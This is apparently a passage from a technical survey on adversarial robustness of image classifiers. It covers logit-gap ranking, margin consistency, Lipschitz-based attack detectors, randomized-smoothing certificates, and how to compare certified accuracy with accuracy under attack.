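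## Can the gap tell which inputs are vulnerable?

Finding the images most likely to be vulnerable only requires ranking them. If images with smaller gaps always lie closer to the decision boundary, they can be ranked by gap without knowing L, the bound on how fast the logits can change that a proof of robustness requires. Computing the gap takes only one run of the network per image.

Some training methods already use the gap to identify vulnerable inputs. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes methods that attack only a subset of the training images, and one of them ranks the images by their signed gap.

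The order can be wrong if the logits change faster near some images than near others. In *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026), as in the local certificates described earlier, the robustness radius depends on the gap divided by a local Lipschitz constant, so images with equal gaps can have very different radii.

### When a threshold on the gap works

In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) call a network margin-consistent if ranking inputs by their gap gives the same order as ranking them by their input margin. They proved that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every budget, some threshold on the gap separates vulnerable inputs from robust ones.

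Margin consistency is sufficient because, for any budget ε, the gap of the vulnerable test image farthest from the boundary can serve as the threshold. Every other vulnerable image is at least as close to the boundary, so its gap is no larger than the threshold, and every robust image is farther away, so its gap is larger.

If the network isn't margin-consistent, some image A is farther from the boundary than another image B, but A's gap is no larger than B's. When the attack budget equals B's distance from the boundary, B is vulnerable and A is robust, but any threshold high enough to flag B also flags A.

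The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value, which depends on the network. In the CIFAR-10 networks that Ngnawé and colleagues tested, the gap threshold that caught 95% of the vulnerable images ranged from 1.2 to 11.0. An image with a gap of 3 would therefore pass in one network and count as vulnerable in another. Finding the threshold requires measuring the distance for at least a sample of images.

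### How well the gap ranks real images

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, most of them from RobustBench, a public collection of robust networks. They estimated the ℓ∞ input margin of all 10,000 test images with FAB, the minimum-distance attack in AutoAttack, with no limit on the size of the change. FAB can only overestimate the margin, so they checked its results against AutoAttack. The share of test images that were correctly classified and had an estimated margin above 8/255 differed from accuracy under AutoAttack by an average of 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 points on CIFAR-100.

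They compared the gaps with these distances using Kendall's rank correlation τ. Ignoring ties, τ is the share of image pairs that both measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.8 means the gap orders 90% of pairs correctly, while a τ of 0 is no better than chance.

The table also includes their smaller tests on ImageNet and on networks trained for ℓ2 robustness. The last column gives the share of robust images that the gap wrongly flags when the threshold is set to flag 95% of the vulnerable ones.

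| Networks | Budget | τ | Robust images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 on CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 0.68–0.82 | 13–33% |
| 13 on CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 0.74–0.85 | 12–30% |
| 10 on CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 0.5 | 0.66–0.80 | 6–22% |
| 5 on ImageNet | ℓ∞ 4/255 | 0.63–0.78 | 25–36% |
| Ding and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 0.28 | 83% |
| Xu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 0.43 | 83% |

For most of these networks the gap is a useful filter, but it is wrong too often to replace an attack or a proof on any single image. It is more reliable for estimating robust accuracy over many images. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked only 500 images to set the threshold, and could then closely estimate most networks' robust accuracy on the whole test set.

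A more robust network doesn't necessarily rank its images better. Xu and colleagues' network had the third-highest accuracy under attack (63.9%) of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks, but the second-lowest τ. The least robust network, at 36.9%, had a τ of 0.75. But the ranking is useful only if the network has some robustness. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), which applies the idea to microscope images of tumours, notes that input margins mean little in networks without adversarial training. Almost every image is vulnerable in such a network, so there are few robust images to separate from the rest.

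### The two exceptions

The two networks with weak correlations came from methods that try to maximise the input margin. One is MMA (Ding and colleagues, 2020), which did much worse under AutoAttack than under PGD in the tests described earlier. The other is by Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023). According to *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), such training can add to the loss a weighted term that increases the distance to the boundary, with a minimum distance that the network should maintain.

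Training for distance could make the gap a worse guide to distance, but Ngnawé and colleagues offer only a general hypothesis about when margin consistency holds. They suggest it holds when the layers before the last preserve distances to the boundary, up to a constant factor. An image twice as far from the boundary in pixels would then also be twice as far in the network's features, and the gap roughly measures the distance in features.

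They tested the two links in this chain separately. The first is between the distance to the nearest adversarial input measured in pixels and that distance measured in features. The second is between the distance in features and the gap.

| CIFAR-10 network | Pixels and features | Features and gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| All others | 0.66–0.83 | 0.69–0.82 |

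Both links are weaker in both exceptions. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't explain why training weakened the links. Unequal spacing between the classes' weights isn't the main cause, because replacing the gap with the exact distance to the boundary in feature space raised τ only from 0.28 to 0.32 and from 0.43 to 0.45.

The features contain information that the gap doesn't capture. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network on the features of 5,000 training images to predict the distances FAB had found. Its predictions raised τ to 0.57 for Ding and colleagues' network and to 0.62 for Xu and colleagues'. These predictions were compared with distances from the same attack, so errors in the FAB distances can't fully explain the gap's weak correlations.

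MMA's training method may explain this, though no one has tested the idea. Ordinary adversarial training uses the same attack size for every image, so an image far from the boundary tends to keep a large gap even after the attack. MMA adapts the attack size to each image, so images at very different distances may all have similarly small gaps at the points where it computes the loss. Training would then do little to make the gap reflect distance.

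Two networks are too few to establish a rule, and one result counts against it. MMA's ℓ2 version, which has the same architecture, had a τ of 0.66, the lowest of the ten ℓ2 networks but only slightly below the next lowest, 0.69. The architecture can't explain Xu and colleagues' result either, because several networks with the same architecture had a τ above 0.7. A proper test would train one architecture with and without the margin term, using several random seeds. Even that would test the effect of maximising the input margin rather than the gap. None of the 32 networks is a 1-Lipschitz network trained for a larger gap, so the study can't show whether such training makes the gap a better or worse indicator.

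### Why a small Lipschitz constant isn't enough

A Lipschitz constant L limits the gap to at most √2 · L times the input margin, but the gap can be much smaller. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives image A a gap of 0.6 with an input margin of 0.5, and image B a gap of 0.3 with an input margin of 1.0. Both gaps are within their limits, which are 0.71 for A and 1.41 for B. At an attack budget of 0.75, A is vulnerable and B is robust, even though A has the larger gap. Any threshold that flags A for having a small gap therefore also flags B.

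The certificates are still valid, because the distances they guarantee, 0.42 for A and 0.21 for B, are both below the true distances. But the certificate for B is much looser. The gap can rank images correctly only if certificates are about equally tight for every image. Lowering L doesn't ensure this, but it holds when the network's score is a signed distance function.

### Detecting images that someone has already attacked

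A successful attack often leaves an image close to the boundary, so a small gap may also be a sign that someone has altered the image. In every network for which Ngnawé and colleagues report figures, at least 99% of the adversarial inputs found by FAB had gaps below the threshold for vulnerable images. But FAB searches for the nearest adversarial input, which lies just across the boundary. An attacker can use the rest of the allowed perturbation to move the image farther across and widen the gap.

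Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, limit how wide that gap can become. Suppose an attack changes the label from a to b. The lead of a over b starts at no less than the clean image's gap and ends at no more than minus the attacked image's gap. It can't fall by more than √2 · L · ε in between, so

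gap of attacked image ≤ √2 · L · ε − gap of clean image.

A detector doesn't have access to the clean image, but the clean gap can't be negative. The detector can therefore block every successful attack within the budget by rejecting every image whose gap is at most √2 · L · ε.

This rule rejects exactly the images whose certified radius doesn't exceed ε, so any clean image with a radius that small causes a false alarm. On SortNet, a Lipschitz network for CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues report that the rule detected every successful attack, with false alarms on 10.5% of clean images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95.0% at 1.0. They report up to about twice as many false alarms for a detector based on SortNet's own certified radii. Since the two rules are equivalent when they use the same bound, the improvement must come from a different calculation of the radius, not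 from the new inequality.

For ordinary networks, whose L is unknown, the simpler of their two detectors works as follows.

1. Record the predicted class of the incoming image and its gap g.
2. Attack the image for up to ten steps within the budget ε, stopping if the label changes. Let g′ be the original class's lead at the end, which is negative if the label has changed.
3. Estimate a local constant L′ = (g − g′) / (√2 · D), where D is ε or the distance moved, whichever is larger.
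4. Reject the image if g + g′ ≤ √2 · L′ · ε.

The attack never moves farther than ε, so D always equals ε. The right-hand side in step 4 is then g − g′, so the estimate of L cancels out and the condition reduces to g′ ≤ 0. The detector therefore rejects an image exactly when its own attack changes the label or produces a tie. Its results are evidence about attacking incoming images, not about the size of their gaps.

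It detected every PGD attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network (VGG16), but the false alarms rose steeply with the budget. Adversarial training reduced them.

| ℓ2 budget | Ordinary: attacks detected | Ordinary: false alarms | Adversarially trained: attacks detected | Adversarially trained: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 15.3% | 92.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 29.5% | 94.9% | 7.0% |
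| 0.3 | 100% | 74.8% | 97.0% | 18.0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92.7% | 98.4% | 29.8% |

The false alarms are clean images that a change within the budget could move to a different label. Flagging them is a mistake if the aim is to catch attackers, but it does correctly identify vulnerable images. A larger budget makes more clean images vulnerable, so the detector rejects more of them.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated the share of successful attacks that met a condition under which detection is provable. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it was between 63% and 83%, depending on the budget. Checking the condition requires the original image, which testers have but a deployed detector doesn't.

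They then tried an attack designed to maximize the gap for the wrong class. On CIFAR-10, the detector still caught every successful attack, but the provable share at a budget of 0.1 fell from 76% to 9%. A more cautious estimate of L′ raised it to 98%. On ImageNet, at most 2.8% of attacks both changed the label and escaped detection. A more direct test would search for adversarial images on which the detector's own ten-step attack fails, for example because its gradient vanishes.

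### Confidence and radius under randomized smoothing

Under randomized smoothing, a network's certified radius may not reflect its confidence. Each noisy copy of the image counts as one vote for its predicted class, whether the network gives that class a probability of 51% or 99%. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a two-class network that assigns 95% of the copies to the same class, each time with barely more confidence in that class than in the other. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is still about 0.41.

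Kumar and colleagues plotted certified radius against the probability of the predicted class for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks from Cohen and colleagues, and found very little correlation. Some CIFAR-10 images had small radii despite high confidence, and many ImageNet images had large radii despite low confidence.

The ImageNet plot is weaker evidence about the confidence gap. With 1,000 classes, the top class can have a low probability and still be far ahead of every other class. The number of noisy copies also capped the radius at about 0.95, so many images had the same radius. And a smoothed classifier's radius depends on the gap between the transformed vote shares, not on the original network's confidence.

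Kumar and colleagues proposed averaging the probabilities instead of counting votes, and certifying how far the average can fall. Suppose the network gives the top class a probability of 0.55 on every noisy copy. A certificate based only on the average must also hold for a network that gives the class a probability of 1 on 55% of the copies and 0 on the rest. With σ = 0.25, it guarantees an average above one half only within a distance of about 0.03. A certificate that also uses the distribution of the probabilities can rule out that worst case. In the ideal case where every possible copy scores 0.55, the average stays at 0.55 however far the image moves. The gain was smaller on real images, but the certificate that used the distribution still covered clearly more of them than the one that used only the average.

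## How should one read a result in which certificates and attack tests disagree?

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are lower and upper bounds on the same quantity only if both tests use the same network, images and set of allowed changes. A reader should check these conditions before looking for a cause in how the network was trained.

### A procedure for one table

1. Check the norm. If an ℓ2 certificate stands beside an ℓ∞ attack, convert one budget into the other.
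2. Check the budget and its units. Many networks rescale the pixel values before the first layer. If that step divides them by 0.25, a radius of 0.5 measured afterwards is only 0.125 on the original 0–1 scale.
3. Check that both tests used the same network. A smoothing certificate covers the smoothed classifier, so an attack on the original network doesn't test it. The number format matters too: Murray could not certify a single image for networks running in 16-bit arithmetic.
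4. Check which images each percentage counts. Murray reports a certified rate, which includes wrong predictions, as well as certified accuracy, which doesn't. The certified rate can exceed accuracy under attack without any contradiction.
5. Check the order. Certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy under attack, which can't exceed clean accuracy.
6. Calculate the share of correct predictions that the attack overturned, and only then look for a cause.

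The norm check matters more for larger images, because converting an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius divides it by √d. A 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers an ℓ∞ change of only about 0.66/255. An ℓ∞ attack can therefore succeed easily against a network with large ℓ2 certificates. Such a result doesn't refute a claim about ℓ2 robustness, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) consider it useful in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, because it may show that the defence has limited practical value.

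Small conflicts can also be due to chance. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reports that papers on randomized smoothing typically certify only 1% of ImageNet's validation images because certification is slow. On those 500 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. If the attack used a different sample, certified accuracy could exceed accuracy under attack by two or three points without a mistake in either test.

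### Two models compared

Suppose all the conditions match, and a paper reports these results for two invented models.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 45% |
| B | 72% | 56% | 50% |

True robust accuracy lies between 45% and 60% for model A and between 50% and 56% for model B. A could be ahead by as much as 10 points or behind by as much as 11, so the table doesn't show which model is more robust.

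The share of undecided images is 15% for A and 6% for B, so further tests on A are likely to narrow the uncertainty more. One model is provably more robust only when its certified accuracy exceeds the other's accuracy under attack. B would meet this condition if a stronger attack lowered A's accuracy to 49%, because B's certified accuracy is at least 50%. A would meet it if a tighter certificate raised its certified accuracy above 56%, which is B's accuracy under attack.

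PGD fails to change the prediction for 75% of the images that A classifies correctly and 78% of those that B classifies correctly. This doesn't make B more robust either, because the two percentages are calculated over different sets of images. If A misclassified every image on which PGD now succeeds, its clean accuracy would fall to 60% and PGD would fail on 100% of the images it still classified correctly, even though A would be no more robust on any image.

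The better choice also depends on how often attacks happen. If an attacker alters a randomly chosen share q of the inputs, the guaranteed accuracy is 80 − 35q percent for A and 72 − 22q percent for B. A's is higher unless q exceeds about 62%. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are unlikely and mistakes under attack do little harm.

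### Patterns and tests

| Pattern | Likely explanations | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy above accuracy under attack | Different norms, budgets, networks or images; otherwise a false certificate | Attack the certified images within the certificate's own norm and budget |
| High accuracy under PGD, certificates near zero | A loose certificate or a weak attack | Run AutoAttack and attacks on rescaled logits; compute a tighter bound |
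| Higher mean radius, lower certified accuracy at the budget | Large radii grew while smaller ones shrank | Plot certified accuracy against the budget |
| Both robust measures fall with clean accuracy | Errors on clean images, often from too much weight on the gap | Compare the shares of correct predictions overturned; check training accuracy; repeat with several seeds |

For a deterministic certificate, one certified image that an attack overturns within the budget proves an error. The totals alone may not reveal it. If certified accuracy is 45% and accuracy under attack is 60%, the certified figure is the lower of the two, as it should be, but the attack could still have overturned some of the certified images. Comparing the results image by image would expose a fault like the one that certified 98.42% of an undefended MNIST network's predictions. Smoothing, by contrast, usually allows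 a 0.1% chance of error per image, so up to about ten false certificates among 10,000 images wouldn't be surprising.

When PGD accuracy is high and certificates are near zero, the attack is easier to improve than the certificate. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, tested networks trained without any defence. One CIFAR-10 network kept 28.7% accuracy under FGSM and 6.3% under PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They then aimed the attack at the second most likely class, which keeps the loss from vanishing, and used smooth approximations of ReLU and max pooling when computing gradients. With both changes, accuracy fell to 6.9% under FGSM and 0.1% under PGD.

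Running an attack for too few steps can have the same effect. Lee and Chandrakasan trained another CIFAR-10 network with an increasingly strong penalty on large weights. Its accuracy after five steps of PGD was 7.11%, compared with 0.12% for a network without the penalty. After 100 steps its accuracy was below 0.1%, and the apparent benefit had disappeared.

Carlini and colleagues list several signs of a faulty attack:

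- FGSM succeeds more often than PGD.
- Doubling the number of steps still lowers accuracy.
- Accuracy rises when the budget grows, or stays above the level of random guessing at a very large budget.
- Attacks that don't use gradients succeed on many images where gradient attacks fail.

They warn that passing such checks doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound. They also recommend combining attacks image by image. Suppose a second attack on model A also leaves 60% accuracy. The combined accuracy is still 60% if both attacks overturn the same images, and would be 40% if they overturned entirely different ones. But A's certificates guarantee at least 45%, so the attacks must overlap on at least 5% of the test images.

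If certificates remain near zero after stronger attacks, the network may still be robust, as adversarially trained networks often are.

### Why a mean is a poor summary

The mean gap depends on the scale of the logits, and large gaps on some inputs can offset errors on others, as in the four-point example. Dividing the gap by a Lipschitz bound removes only the effect of scale. Suppose one network classifies ten images correctly, each with a certified radius of 0.5, and another classifies five of them correctly, each with a radius of 1.2, and misclassifies the rest. If wrong predictions count as zero, the mean radius is 0.5 for the first network and 0.6 for the second. At a budget of 0.4, certified accuracy is 100% for the first and 50% for the second.

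Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, found the same problem in published training methods. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results with noise of σ = 1. The first network was trained on images with random noise. The second was trained with MACER, which directly maximises the certified radius.

| Measure | Noise only | MACER |
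|---|---|---|
| Mean certified radius | 0.534 | 0.760 |
| Clean accuracy | 51.5% | 39.5% |
| Certified at 0.25 | 44.1% | 36.9% |
| Certified at 0.5 | 36.5% | 34.6% |
| Certified at 0.75 | 29.4% | 31.7% |
| Certified at 1.0 | 23.8% | 28.9% |
| Certified at 2.0 | 6.0% | 18.6% |

MACER raised the mean radius by 42%, but it is the better method only at budgets above a threshold between 0.5 and 0.75. Sun and colleagues then designed a method that discards difficult images partway through training and concentrates on easy ones. Its mean radius of 0.844 was the highest of the seven methods they compared at this noise level, and its clean accuracy was 42.0%.

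Smoothing makes the mean radius especially sensitive to easy images, because the radius rises steeply as the top class's probability approaches 1. With σ = 1, raising that probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. The mean also depends on the number of noisy copies. Suppose a problem has two equally common classes. One classifier always predicts the same class, so it is wrong half the time, and another gives the right class a probability of 0.9 on every image. With 100 copies per image, the second has a slightly higher mean radius, 0.756 compared with 0.750. With the usual 100,000 copies, the first has the higher mean, about 1.9 compared with at most 1.28.

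Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii instead, using the best noise level for each one. This is a fair way to compare training methods, but the resulting curve combines several networks that can't be deployed as one classifier. A curve for a single network must use the same noise level σ at every radius.

A full curve shows accuracy at every budget, starting at clean accuracy and falling wherever images lose their robustness. If two curves cross, neither network is better at all budgets. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019), Göpfert proposed replacing results at a single budget with such curves. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) showed that rankings can depend heavily on the chosen budget and norm.

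Certified curves take almost no extra work, since each image's radius already determines the budgets at which it counts as certified. Attack curves need an estimate of each image's distance to the decision boundary. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) obtained these estimates with groups of minimum-distance attacks, using up to 12,000 forward and backward passes per image. It also ran AutoAttack at different ℓ2 budgets, and 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking. But changes in rank can exaggerate small differences, and each network was tested on only 1,000 images. Under ℓ∞, only one pair of networks reversed order above the standard budget.

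Scionis and colleagues also summarise each curve in one number, the area under it divided by the area under an ideal curve. The ideal curve uses the largest distance that any of the networks achieves on each image. This index does not require choosing a budget, but the area under a network's curve equals its mean distance, with misclassified images counted as zero. Large distances on easy images can therefore make up for errors on difficult ones, as they can with the mean radius.

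### What a certificate is worth in use

Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs to attack tests where both are possible, but they point out that a proof about a set of test images guarantees nothing about any other image. Mangal and colleagues reply that if new images come from the same source as the test set, certified accuracy on the test set estimates certified accuracy on new images. With 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that certified accuracy on new images is at most about 1.2 percentage points lower than on the test set. With 500 images, the limit is about 5.5 points. Accuracy under attack has a similar sampling error, and it also covers only the attacks that someone has tried.

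A deployed system can certify each incoming image and decline to answer when the certified radius is below ε. Mangal and colleagues prove that an attacker who can alter an image by at most ε can't change any answer this system gives. The original image lies within ε of the altered one, so a certificate at the altered image also covers the original, and the network gives both the same label. The answer may still be wrong, but only if the network already misclassified the original.

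Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that altered images can have certificates too, so having one doesn't show that an image is genuine. Suppose an attacker moves an image by 0.5, to a point where the network predicts the wrong class with a valid certified radius of 0.3. A system that required a radius of 0.5 would have rejected the image. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker with a known limit, but they doubt whether real attackers respect such a limit. Rotating an image slightly, for instance, can produce a very large ℓ2 change.

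Mangal and colleagues note that if a system declines to answer when a check fails, an attacker can exploit those failures to make it less useful. With a global Lipschitz bound, the certified radius can't shrink by more than the distance the image moves. If the system answers only when the radius is at least ε, an image therefore needs an original radius of 2ε to guarantee an answer after an attack of size ε. For example, BRONet-M certifies 69.9% of CIFAR-10 images at 36/255 and 55.3% at 72/255. If it answered only when the radius was at least 36/255, an attack of up to that size could never turn a correct answer into a wrong one, but the system would be guaranteed to answer correctly on only 55.3% of images.

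Such checks are practical only if they are fast, which favours Lipschitz certificates over smoothing. Mangal and colleagues report that leading methods for verifying already trained networks could take five minutes per image, even when the network was small and adversarially trained. They conclude that certification is useful mainly when training prepares the network for it.

Cullen and colleagues also worry that an attacker who sees the certified radius can use it to guide the search, so they would show it only to trusted users. Hiding the radius gives little protection under the usual assumption that the attacker knows the whole defence and can calculate it. They also fear that the word "guarantee" will lead people to neglect other protections, a problem they call "security theater". That is plausible, but they support it by comparison with privacy guarantees, not with a study of how people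 behave when they use certificates.

For a network that already has a Lipschitz bound, reporting both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack takes little more work than running the attacks, and the difference between them is the share of inputs whose robustness remains undecided. Choosing which kind of network to use is harder. De Palma and colleagues write that resistance to strong attack tests is generally considered enough for many practical uses, but that possible new attacks cast doubt on it where safety is critical. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, SABR's certified accuracy is still less than half the accuracy under attack of Bartoldson and colleagues' adversarially trained network.
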